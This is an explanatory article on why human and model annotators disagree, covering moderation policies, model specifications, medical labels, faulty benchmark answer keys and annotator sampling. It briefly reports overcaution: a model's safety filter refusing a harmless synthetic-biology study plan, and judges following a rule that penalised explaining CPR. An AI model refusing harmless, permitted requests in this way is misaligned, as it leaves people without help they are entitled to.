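| Operational failure: the annotator misunderstands the task or carries it out wrongly | Rating the user's message when the task is to rate the chatbot's reply | Better training and quality control |
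| Policy ambiguity: the wording leaves room for interpretation | A ban on "offensive language" that doesn't mention quotation | A clearer policy |
| Value pluralism: annotators hold different views of what is harmful | People from different cultures judge the same reply differently | Deliberation about how to accommodate the views |

A majority vote may overrule the person who misread the task, but it leaves the ambiguous policy as it was.

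The table has no row for a post that lacks information, like the four in the pilot that needed the rest of the thread. To identify such posts, *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) has each annotator mark a range of acceptable ratings on a scale instead of a single point. If Maria marks 10 to 20 for toxicity and Tom marks 70 to 80, both are sure and they disagree. If both mark 10 to 80, neither is sure. The average width of the ranges measures ambiguity. Disagreement depends on how much the ranges overlap, compared with how much ranges of those widths would overlap by chance. Ambiguous items get more context, and disputed ones go to a group of annotators who discuss each item and propose a general guideline.

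Chen and Zhang tried this on 50 word pairs rated for similarity and 50 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages rated for toxicity. In the most ambiguous tenth of each set, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments. In the most disputed tenth of each set, new guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the word pairs and 11.2% for the comments. Each tenth is only five items, and the most extreme items in any set tend to look less extreme when measured again, so the true effects may be smaller.

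They also warn against using the wrong remedy. When they added context to every item, disagreement rose by about 2% for the word pairs and 3.5% for the comments. These increases are small, but they suggest that more information can give people more to disagree about. When they simulated choosing a remedy for each item, both kinds of uncertainty fell among the treated items, but the improvement was not statistically significant once the untreated items were included.

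### Learning a person's rule from their labels

People can't always explain accurately why they chose a label, so Oesterling and colleagues try to work out each person's implicit rule from labels alone. They call the result an *annotator policy model*.

They start with a list of concepts that might matter to safety. To build it, they had GPT-4o extract relevant words and phrases from an existing safety dataset, then merged similar ones until 483 remained. Software marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average. The concepts are supposed to be factual, such as "mentions a weapon", and to leave open whether the mention is harmful.

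A simple program then looks for combinations of concepts that predict each annotator's "unsafe" labels. One version produces rules such as "unsafe if the text mentions a weapon and gives instructions, or if it mentions drugs and a child." A text counts as safe unless a rule applies. Because every annotator's rules use the same concepts, the researchers can list the rules that one person seems to follow and another doesn't.

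The researchers first tested the method on language models. They told GPT-4o to label texts as "Alice", who considers weapons safe, and as "Bob", who considers drugs safe. As expected, the rules unique to Alice were all about drugs, and those unique to Bob were all about weapons. The researchers also edited texts to remove what had triggered a rule, and in most cases the annotating model's label for the edited text matched the policy model's prediction. Some edits only added a disclaimer.

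Real differences are subtler than Alice's and Bob's. Any two of the five language models tested gave conflicting labels to 10% to 20% of a set of chatbot replies about drugs and weapons, even when both models came from the same developer. The policy models mispredicted 17% to 29% of these annotators' labels. When a policy model's error is at least as large as the disagreement it is supposed to explain, a difference between two sets of rules may reflect prediction errors more than differences between the annotators. Managers should check any rule that differs against actual posts before acting on it.

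The findings about people come from DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated. Oesterling and colleagues compared each person's rules with rules learned from expert labels, and found three patterns:

- Some annotators called a reply unsafe when the user had written something harmful, even if the chatbot had answered safely. The researchers classed this as an operational failure, because the task was to rate only the reply.
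- Some annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing the request or correcting the user. The researchers classed this as policy ambiguity, because nothing in the policy settled whether deflection was enough.
- Some annotators objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics, which can prolong the conversation. The researchers again blamed an unclear policy.

The first two patterns could be the same one. An annotator who thinks a friendly answer to a hateful remark is a bad answer will label replies unsafe when the user is hateful, and the labels alone can't distinguish that person from someone who rated the wrong message. Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge that their models show what people disagree on but not why. A manager would still have to ask a few annotators what they thought they were rating.

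When they also compared groups, millennials' majority labels produced a rule against kindly changing the subject when a user makes false claims, but older annotators' labels did not. The rule applied to a conversation in which a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot went on to ask about Mount Everest. One conversation can't establish a difference in values between generations. The researchers also haven't tested whether policies revised with the help of these models produce better agreement.

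### Stress-testing the rules for AI models

AI developers write guidelines for their models as well as for annotators. A *model specification*, or constitution, describes how a developer wants its models to behave, and developers use it to train models and judge their answers. A vague rule can therefore make training inconsistent, just as it makes labels inconsistent.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for faulty rules by looking for disagreement among models. They generated more than 410,000 requests that each set two values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve costs. Twelve models answered each request, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how far it favoured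 or opposed each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores for whichever value divided the models more.

They then asked three models from different developers to judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with the published specification that OpenAI had trained all five to follow. All five models failed together in 9.7% of the scenarios with the most disagreement and 0.7% of those with the least. They reason that if five quite different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies. In some scenarios, helping the user risked breaking a safety rule, while refusing broke the instruction to assume good intentions.

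The 9.7% figure counts an answer as a failure if at least two of the three judges called it either non-compliant or ambiguous. If one judge's objection is enough, the figure rises to 49.4%. By the two-judge standard, at least one model passed in more than 90% of the high-disagreement scenarios, so disagreement is useful for choosing which rules to inspect first but is weak evidence that a rule is flawed.

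The judges had a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.42, and any two of them agreed on 68% to 77% of answers. Their explanations show where the specification was unclear. For example, one user asked for a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. One judge passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while another failed it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate. A specification writer could respond by deciding whether the duty to be accurate covers omissions and adding the case as an example.

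### Rewriting rules automatically

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) went further and had software repair the rules. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models and chose the five that caused the most disagreement. A single language model played 12 "interpreters", each with instructions based on a legal method of reading statutes. One interpreter stuck to the literal words, another looked to the rule's purpose, and a third assumed that any omission was deliberate.

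The researchers measured disagreement by *entropy*, which is 0 when all 12 interpreters give the same verdict, about 0.41 when they split eleven to one, and 1 when they split six to six. They trained a smaller model to rewrite the rules, rewarding it for reducing entropy and for making few changes. The second reward was meant to protect the original meaning. They then tested the rewritten rules on 5,000 real chatbot conversations that they had kept out of the training.

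| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, reputation, property and similar rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
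| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

On average, entropy fell from 0.34 to 0.04, a reduction of almost 90%. The first rule suggests how a small edit could have such a large effect. A cake recipe does nothing to discourage torture, so under the original rule a literal reader may fail it while a reader who considers the rule's purpose passes it. Under the revised rule both can pass it, because the recipe obviously doesn't promote torture. But the revised rule is also less strict, since a neutral account of a torture method might comply with it and break the original.

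The last two revisions are harder to see as clarifications, because "prioritize actions that reduce global risks" is hardly more precise than "minimize overall threats". Entropy would be equally low whether all 12 interpreters agreed that ordinary answers pass the new rule or all agreed that they fail it. One model played every interpreter, so the experiment can't show that different models, let alone different people, would now agree.

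Seven people compared the old and new rules, and most found no substantial change of meaning in the five revisions above. They were less happy with a simpler method, which showed a model three difficult conversations and asked it for a better rule. That method turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting safety. This is an extreme case of fitting a rule to a few examples, and a good reason for someone to read the revised guidelines even when the agreement score has improved. He et al. accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

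They also tried leaving the rules alone and telling five models how to interpret them. This generally reduced disagreement, but the best method of interpretation varied from rule to rule. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, 11 of the 12 methods increased disagreement overall. An annotation project could similarly tell annotators to follow the exact wording, or to follow the purpose when the wording doesn't fit, but it should test that instruction like any other.

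### When the rule isn't at fault

Models can disagree for reasons unrelated to a rule's wording. Zhang and colleagues found many biology requests that Claude 4 Opus refused and Claude 4 Sonnet answered, including a harmless one for a plan to study synthetic biology. They attribute most of the difference to a separate safety filter on Opus, which rewriting the specification would not have changed. The 12 models also come from developers with different training data and specifications, so disagreement among all of them is weaker evidence of a flaw in OpenAI's specification than disagreement among OpenAI's own five.

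Judges differ in strictness too. Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, scored models' compliance with published rulebooks, then had judges from two other developers score some of the same answers against the same rules. One model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.22 depending on the judge, but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

The judges also agreed on 84% of the Claude models' answers but only 64% of those from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which complied less well. Rhodes and Singer conclude that weaker models give more borderline answers, and that judges differ on these. The mix of rules probably varied between models, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a company whose annotators start to disagree more should check whether the posts have become harder to label before it rewrites its guidelines.

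A few simple checks help separate these explanations. The company can include some posts that plainly break the rule and some that plainly don't, since better wording is unlikely to help an annotator who gets those wrong. It can repeat some items to see whether annotators, human or model, change their answers. It can also look at each annotator's labels under other rules to see who is strict in general. The strongest test is still to change only the rule and see whether annotators disagree less on new items.

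A rule can also be wrong when nobody disagrees about it. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) examined an OpenAI rule about preventing imminent harm, which required models to act against immediate danger but also to give only generic advice, with a disclaimer about their lack of expertise. Judges following this wording marked several models down for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Reviewing only the items that annotators disagree on would never reveal this flaw, so each round should include a few items on which everyone agreed.

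### When to stop

The loop has fixed most of what it can when the remaining splits no longer cluster around particular rules. A low rate of disagreement doesn't prove that this has happened. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* reports that after revision, all five annotators chose different labels on only about 1% of items, and infers that unclear guidelines did not cause the remaining disagreement. But a rule with two plausible readings would usually divide five people three to two, and hardly ever five ways. Reading the split items is a more reliable check. The company also shouldn't keep adding rules just to raise the agreement score, because it may end up, like the television researchers, with consistent labels that its users wouldn't recognize.

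Some splits persist because any clarification would favour one set of values over another. Suppose several of the remaining disputes about quotation involve people who quote in full a slur that a stranger shouted at them. Some annotators think victims should be able to report abuse in the exact words. Others think members of the same group shouldn't have to come across the slur on a gardening forum. Both sides understand the rule and the posts. The manager could easily settle the matter with a sentence, and agreement would rise, but that would mean deciding whose interests come first.

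Oesterling and colleagues admit that the line between ambiguity and conflicting values is often blurred. Their example is a principle from Claude's constitution that asks for answers that encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". The words are vague, and making them precise requires choosing between different ideas of freedom and equality. To tell ambiguity from a conflict of values, the manager can ask whether the policy's purpose already supplies the answer. If the company wrote its rule to stop users from insulting one another, a teacher's question about a novel is clearly acceptable, and the manager can say so in the guidelines. But that purpose doesn't determine whether a victim may quote a slur in full.

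Annotators shouldn't settle such questions by discussion either. Chen and Zhang told their discussion groups that a guideline only had to make clear what to do, and that there was no single correct answer. That instruction is harmless for deciding how to compare two words, but on a real forum it would let a few crowdworkers set policy for everyone else.

The decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the policy, such as the company's head of moderation. The manager can help by presenting the possible rules with real examples, an estimate of how many posts each would affect, and annotators' arguments on both sides. The person responsible may also leave annotators some discretion. He et al. point out that lawmakers sometimes write broad standards on purpose because they can't foresee every case, but that courts and published records then help keep interpretations in check. A forum has no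 courts, so it should at least write down what it decided and why. Until it has done so, it should tell annotators which posts to escalate.

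## Labelling when a right answer exists but is uncertain

Annotators labelling a dark spot on a patient's skin have to find the right answer, and sometimes the material they have doesn't contain it. A head of dermatology can't settle their disagreement by choosing a rule, as the forum company's head of moderation can with quoted slurs.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which six dermatologists looked at a photograph of a skin lesion and listed the conditions it might be, with the most likely first. Five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and four listed haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. But two ranked haemangioma alone in first place, and only one ranked melanoma alone in first place. A project that counts mentions would label the lesion melanoma, while one that counts sole first choices would label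 it haemangioma.

### Missing information and lasting doubt

Stutz and colleagues distinguish *annotation uncertainty*, which comes from slips, inexperience or poor labelling tools, from *inherent uncertainty*, which comes from the limits of the evidence. Hiring more dermatologists or training them better reduces annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

"Inherent" here means that the photograph alone can't settle the question. A doctor who could ask how long the spot has been there, or send a sample to a laboratory, might settle it in a week. So a manager also has to ask whether the missing evidence exists and whether the project can get it. Uncertainty is *reducible* if further information would remove it and *irreducible* if it would remain even with all the available evidence.

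Researchers sometimes don't ask what causes disagreement. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling*, Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues (2026) treat expert disagreement as a direct reflection of irreducible ambiguity, and train models on the experts' vote shares to estimate that ambiguity. The vote shares may well be useful for this, but they also reflect slips and missing context.

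The best evidence on which kind of doubt divides experts comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations for testing chatbots. Physicians read a chatbot's answer and judged whether it met a stated criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Each case is a combination of a conversation, an answer and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

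For some of the conversations, a separate panel of physicians had recorded what kind of uncertainty the user's question involved:

| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Cases with disagreement | Odds of disagreement, relative to no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only irreducible (genuine medical uncertainty) | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Some reducible (missing context or ambiguous phrasing) | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

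Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the question was vague, but no more often than usual when medicine had no firm answer. This suggests that a manager should check the cases where physicians disagreed for missing facts before paying for more doctors.

This result covers only the physicians' judgments of answers, not their diagnoses. Two doctors who can't say which of two treatments is better can still agree that a chatbot was right to call the evidence mixed, but they might well disagree if asked to choose the treatment themselves.

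The figure of 2.55 also follows directly from the raw percentages, so the analysis doesn't seem to have adjusted for the criteria. Across HealthBench, disagreement was 30.0% on criteria about asking the user for context and 19.2% on criteria about expressing doubt. If vague questions came with criteria about asking for context more often, that would explain part of the gap.

No one tested whether supplying the missing context reduced disagreement, either. In Chen and Zhang's small experiment, context helped with the most ambiguous items, but adding it everywhere slightly increased disagreement. Real users also ask vague questions, and a benchmark that filled in every gap would no longer test whether a chatbot detects missing context.

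### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas also report that 81.8% of the variance in the judgements is specific to the case, and conclude that the ceiling on agreement is largely structural. They reached this figure with a statistical model that had one term for the physician and one for the criterion:

| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
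| Everything else | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

They interpret the last row as noise in the physicians' judgement. But the model has no term for the case, so the row also includes real differences between answers. If two physicians agree that one answer meets a criterion and another fails it, they haven't disagreed, yet the difference between the answers still counts towards the 81.8%.

A rough calculation, not in Borgohain and Mariathas's paper but based on its figures, separates disagreement within cases from differences between them. With yes-or-no labels, the variance within a case is half the probability that two physicians disagree about it. The average pairwise disagreement was 0.22, so the variance within cases is about 0.11, or 61% of the total of 0.18. The other 0.07 lies between cases. The criteria account for about 0.03 of that, which leaves 0.04 for other differences between answers that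 physicians agreed in recognizing. By this estimate, more than a quarter of the supposed noise, the 0.15 that the criteria don't explain, isn't disagreement.

The analysis explains little of the disagreement among physicians. The tags for uncertainty account for only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Strict or lenient individuals matter even less, since removing the votes of seven unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because physicians would change their own answers if they judged a case again. No physician judged the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time for breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline abnormality.

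### Getting better evidence

If the missing evidence exists, getting it is usually the best remedy, such as a biopsy for a suspicious mole. But laboratory results can also be disputed. Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, cite a study of 60 melanoma cases at three Spanish hospitals in which agreement on the tissue samples had a kappa of only about 0.5.

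Doctors mostly biopsy spots that worry them, so a dataset limited to biopsied spots will contain too few ordinary moles. And if annotators can see evidence that the model can't, the label may depend on something the photograph doesn't show. Using such labels is fair if the purpose is to learn how much can be predicted from a photograph, but a low score then doesn't prove that a better model would do better.

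When no immediate test exists, a later outcome can serve as the reference. *Objective Assessment of Ideomotor Limb Apraxia Using Markerless Computer Vision* proposes scoring the movements of people who have trouble with learned actions, and would check the raters' scores against outside facts such as how well patients use tools and how they change over time.

The outcome may measure something other than what the annotators were asked to judge. A tumour that doctors find two years after a scan may not have been there at the time of the scan. Once a surgeon removes a suspicious growth, nobody learns what it would have become. Patients who recover may also stop coming back, which leaves the project with outcomes mainly for those who stay sick.

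### Adjudication and deference

When no more evidence is available, many projects ask another expert to settle the disagreement. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* that the adjudicator's label is just one more opinion. If two radiologists disagree and a third sides with one of them, the vote is two to one, and a different third radiologist might have sided with the other. This argument is a little too sceptical when the adjudicator specialises in the condition, or points out a fracture that the others missed and can now see. But it is right about ambiguous images, and Stutz and colleagues likewise warn that adjudication generally can't resolve inherent uncertainty.

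Discussion can also lead annotators to agree out of deference. Suppose two junior doctors think a shadow is scar tissue and a professor says it is a tumour. If the juniors give way, the record shows three votes for a tumour, and readers can't tell whether the juniors were persuaded by evidence or deferred to the professor's rank.

Annotators should each label the item and write down a reason before discussing it, and the project should keep those first labels. The adjudicator should see the reasons without the names and be allowed to rule "cannot tell from this image". The apraxia proposal similarly calls for at least three independent raters and a report of their agreement before any adjudication.

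A project can also raise agreement by choosing whose labels to use. In *Development of a Deep-Learning Model for Automated Detection and Quantification of Bleeding*, five surgeons assessed 60 images from spinal operations. The average overlap between two surgeons' markings was 0.66 on the Dice scale, where 1 means identical. When the researchers kept only the three most consistent surgeons, the average rose to 0.78, although the images were no clearer. The two dropped surgeons may have been careless, or they may have applied a different but reasonable idea of what counts as bleeding, and the overlap scores can't show which.

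### Recording a probability

A project can record how likely each answer is instead of forcing a decision. The simplest method is to keep each answer's share of the annotators' votes, which a majority label leaves out.

Six dermatologists are a small sample, however, so their vote shares are uncertain. Stutz and colleagues therefore generate many sets of probabilities compatible with the dermatologists' lists and count how often the leading diagnosis changes. With a medium level of trust in the annotators, the leading diagnosis was clearly unstable for at least a quarter of the cases. The researchers had to choose that level of trust themselves. If they had assumed perfectly reliable annotators, their results would have shown no annotation uncertainty for the same photographs.

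A vote share also isn't the probability of a disease. If 60% of doctors say "melanoma", the chance of melanoma may be 20% or 90%, depending on what doctors tend to miss and how readily they suspect cancer. To find out, the project would need to look at biopsy results for lesions with similar votes.

### Leaving uncertain items out

Some projects drop the items that experts can't settle. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* describes a model that distinguishes two kinds of skin growth. When six specialists split three to three on a case, the researchers left it out of their accuracy figures for each kind because the correct diagnosis remained unclear. That is a defensible way to calculate accuracy, but the figures then don't cover these uncertain cases, which clinics will still see.

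In Elangovan and colleagues' analysis of 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists supplied the reference labels and three others were tested against the majority. On average across findings, the three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five were unanimous, but only 63% when they split three to two. A test that leaves out split items is therefore much easier than real use.

Keeping those items in can mislead in another way. These are the results for spotting support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers:

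| Vote among the five reference radiologists | X-rays | Accuracy of the other radiologists | Accuracy of Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% |
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% |

The model looks nearly as good as the doctors on X-rays where the doctors disagreed, but it is far behind on those where they were unanimous. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement, which is better than dropping the split items or mixing them with the rest.

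They explain the pattern with a coin toss. If 60% of experts choose the majority label, another expert will match it about 60% of the time, which is hardly better than a coin toss. This correctly describes how often an expert matches the majority, but it doesn't mean that experts are guessing. If CT scans later supplied the real answers, a good radiologist might do much better than a coin toss on the same X-rays.

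Excluding items doesn't always make a test easier. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 716 cases and kept the 318 that all three dermatologists considered gradable. It then dropped another 240 because their published labels had structural problems. Compared with those 240, the remaining 78 had more possible diagnoses per case, and the dermatologists were less confident about them. A project that excludes items should report how many it dropped and how they differed from the rest.

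### One model, several verdicts

The same model can score differently depending on which reference labels it is compared with. *Fluid and White Matter Suppression contrasts MRI improves Deep Learning detection* tested a model that finds multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans. Its median F1, a score that penalizes both missed lesions and false alarms, was 0.615 against one annotator's labels and 0.667 against an expert consensus.

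Disagreement between graders matters when a hospital tests a model on labels from elsewhere. In *A deep learning model for automated identification of age-related macular degeneration atrophy*, two groups of graders labelled the same 200 eye scans and agreed with a kappa of 0.65. The model had done worse on the second group's dataset. The researchers give the graders' inconsistency as one plausible reason, along with differences in the scans.

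Stutz and colleagues found that, even with the same annotators, a skin-condition model's accuracy could vary by up to 4 percentage points depending on which plausible set of labels they treated as the truth. Lionetti and colleagues also found that scoring models against vote shares instead of majority labels often changed their ranking, sometimes including which model came first.

Relying on majority labels can also weaken safety margins. Some diagnostic systems give a list of possible conditions, long enough to include the right one at a chosen rate. Stutz et al. (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, set that rate at 72% using majority labels for skin conditions. Measured against what the experts had written, the lists fell short of that rate by 10% on average, so a doctor who relied on it would have trusted them too much.

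### When the answer key is wrong

Like photographs, exam questions can be mislabelled, even though they come with answer keys, because the people who write the keys make mistakes. As models improve, mistakes in the key account for a larger share of the models' apparent errors.

For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review 250 questions from four physics benchmarks that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed. In 143 cases (57.2%) the question or its reference answer was faulty, and in 95 (38%) the grading system had rejected a correct answer. The model had made a genuine mistake in only 12 (4.8%). One answer key gave the ratio of two quantities that can't be negative as −√2, when the correct answer was 2 − √2. Another question asked for an electron's flight time but gave no distance or speed.

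Strong models are good at detecting such faults. If several of them reject the key, or each gives a different answer, something may be wrong with the question. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), researchers checked every exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. Two questions, both from a high-school statistics exam, had wrong keys. The rest were hard, relied on images or referred to other questions. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used a statistical model of the answers to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items.

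*SALUS* (2026) audited a random sample from BIRD, a test of turning questions into database queries. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) recalculated the answers to a tax benchmark after finding that the program behind it did not apply one of the benchmark's own rules. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited medical exam questions, most of which other models had disagreed on or got wrong.

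| Audit | Questions checked | Faulty | What it implies for the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SALUS* | 200 chosen at random | 68 (34%) | An error rate of roughly 27% to 41% |
| Ansari and colleagues, physics part of Humanity's Last Exam | 98 of 202, all failed by one model | 86 | An error rate of at least 43% |
| *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* | All 300, for one missing rule | 27 (9%) | An error rate of at least 9% |
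| *From Small to Large* | 612, mostly difficult | 125 (20%) | No estimate, because the sample was not random |

Benchmark errors can persist for a long time. BIRD's maintainers revised the benchmark in November 2025 but left 47 of the 68 faulty tasks unchanged. Land notes that developers often build new benchmarks from older ones and copy the errors along with the questions.

Correcting an answer key can change scores a little or a lot. Removing the 125 faulty medical questions raised every model's score by two to three points and barely changed the ranking. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, corrections raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score from 47.3% to 78.7%.

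The size of that second increase depends partly on which questions the physicists reviewed. They looked only at questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed, and removed 86 of them. A score of 47.3% on 202 questions is about 96 correct answers, and 96 out of the remaining 116 would be 83%, so the removals alone could account for the whole rise. This isn't a problem if the 86 questions really were faulty, but it makes the result depend heavily on the reviewers' judgement. Reviewing only GPT-5.6-Sol's failures may also have favoured it over its rivals, since faulty questions that only another model had failed stayed in the test. Claude Fable 5 was almost level with GPT-5.6-Sol before the audit and three points behind afterwards.

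Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 cases and gave different verdicts on 56, which a third review settled. In 34 of those 56, they disagreed only about whether the question or the grading was at fault, so they agreed on whether the model was at fault in 174 of the 196 cases. But all the reviewers had seen a preliminary review written by an AI, which could have led both of them to the same mistake. For two other benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach before reading the reference solution, which is a better safeguard.

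### When everyone agrees and everyone is wrong

Auditors shouldn't replace an answer key just because models agree on a different answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compared three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions about images. On 134 questions (8.9%), every usable answer was the same and contradicted the key. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with about 26% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Those figures treat the key as correct, so they include some questions that the models got right. Even so, with this much overlap, three matching answers are much weaker evidence against the key than they would be if the models' mistakes were unrelated.

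The medical audit offers a more direct check. It covered 94 questions on which at least eight of the twelve models had given the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. The auditor first answered each question without seeing the models' answers, and a second reviewer was then told to defend the key. The audit upheld the fault in the key in only 59 of the 94 cases. The auditor was itself a language model, so it could have shared some of the other models' mistakes. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, uses models only to find suspicious questions and leaves the final decision to experts.

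Experts can make the same mistakes as each other too. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, asked six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, to diagnose 190 magnified skin images that five types of neural network had all misclassified. The doctors' diagnoses matched the reference label 29.6% of the time, compared with 66.2% for 80 images that every network had got right. Most of the doctors mistook 18 of 58 melanomas for ordinary moles and recognized none of 14 basal cell carcinomas, another skin cancer.

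Errors in the reference labels probably don't explain this, because laboratory tests had confirmed 245 of the 254 labels that the researchers could trace for difficult images. Blurred images explain part of it. These were majority verdicts, and the doctors often disagreed, but a whole group can also make the same mistake. If a melanoma looks exactly like a mole, ten careful dermatologists may all call it a mole, and a project that relied on their votes would record the wrong label as certain.

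Searching for disagreement will never find a wrong label that every annotator chose, or a flawed rule that nobody disputes. An audit also has to check some unanimous items against evidence the annotators didn't have.

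## Collecting differing opinions on purpose

Before the forum company's head of moderation writes a rule that covers "Send the whole lot of them home", the company may want to know what its users think of such posts. To find out, it needs descriptive annotation, in which annotators give their own judgement and nobody corrects it. The company can learn about people's opinions from a seven-to-three split, but only if it chose the right people and asked them a clear question.

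### Choosing the people and the question

The company first has to decide whose opinions it wants. It could survey its users or the immigrants whom such posts attack, though few of those immigrants may use the forum. A survey of one group can't replace a survey of the other.

The workers available on a crowdwork site may not represent the wider population. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for small paid tasks, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. They recommend recruiting a representative sample and limiting how many items each person labels, because otherwise a few prolific workers can supply most of the opinions in a dataset.

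A random sample may include very few members of a small group, so the company can recruit extra people from that group. It then has to correct for this when it calculates an overall result. If a group makes up 5% of users but 25% of annotators, its labels should count for 5% of the total.

The question should ask for the annotator's own view, as in "Do you find this post hateful?" Annotators could take "Is this post hateful?" as a question about the law, the forum's rules or what most people think. In *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues showed people AI-generated images and asked how harmful they found each one, then how harmful others would find it. When annotators gave their own view, a Black annotator had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score than a White annotator, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When they estimated other people's views, the probability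 was 0.53. The gap between women and men also narrowed, from 0.55 to 0.52. A vague question that leads people to guess what others think may therefore hide some of the differences the survey is meant to find.

Annotators also need options besides the two labels. Someone who can't tell who "them" refers to in a post should be able to answer "unsure". Someone who understands the post but thinks either label is defensible should have a separate option, such as "both are reasonable". If the form offers only the two labels, both people will pick one, and opinion will look more sharply divided than it is.

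Fleisig and colleagues also recommend telling annotators what their labels are for. They cite an experiment in which people were less likely to say that someone had broken a rule than to say that the facts amounting to a violation were present. Users may likewise find a post hateful and still not want it removed. If the company wants to know both, it should ask separately whether the post is hateful and whether it should be removed.

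The company should keep every label, along with an anonymous code for the person who gave it. It can still calculate a majority later, but if it stores only the majority, it loses the individual labels.

To compare groups later, the company needs to ask annotators about their background, with their consent. For DICES, the set of chatbot conversations that Oesterling and colleagues analysed, annotators signed a consent form, answered background questions only after they had finished labelling, and could choose "Prefer not to answer" for any question. Most people seem willing to share such details. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) reports that over 95% of participants filled in its questionnaire.

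Questions about annotators' habits and opinions may be more useful than the usual ones about age, gender and ethnicity. Fleisig and colleagues report that for hate speech, people's use of social media and whether they consider toxic content a problem greatly helped predict their labels, while gender and education did not. The company might ask whether annotators have been targets of online abuse. It should ask only for what it will use, because an unusual combination of answers can identify somebody in a published dataset.

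### How many annotators it takes to estimate a split

Suppose 60% of users find the post hateful and 40% don't, and the company asks five users at random. The majority of the five will give the wrong answer about the population if three, four or all five of them come from the 40%. The chance of that is

10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.230 + 0.077 + 0.010 = 0.317

So the company would get the wrong majority nearly a third of the time, even if all five answered carefully and honestly.

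| Annotators | Chance of the wrong majority | Approximate margin of error for the 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | ±55 points |
| 5 | 32% | ±43 points |
| 11 | 25% | ±29 points |
| 25 | 15% | ±19 points |
| 101 | 2% | ±10 points |

The margins come from the usual formula, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4/n), where n is the number of annotators. The formula is unreliable for three or five people, but that is too few to estimate a percentage anyway.

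Five annotators can't reliably distinguish a divided population from one that nearly agrees. They will vote four to one that a post is hateful 26% of the time if 60% of the population considers it hateful, and 33% of the time if 90% does. With three annotators and a population divided 60 to 40, the vote will be unanimous 28% of the time, and the post will look uncontroversial.

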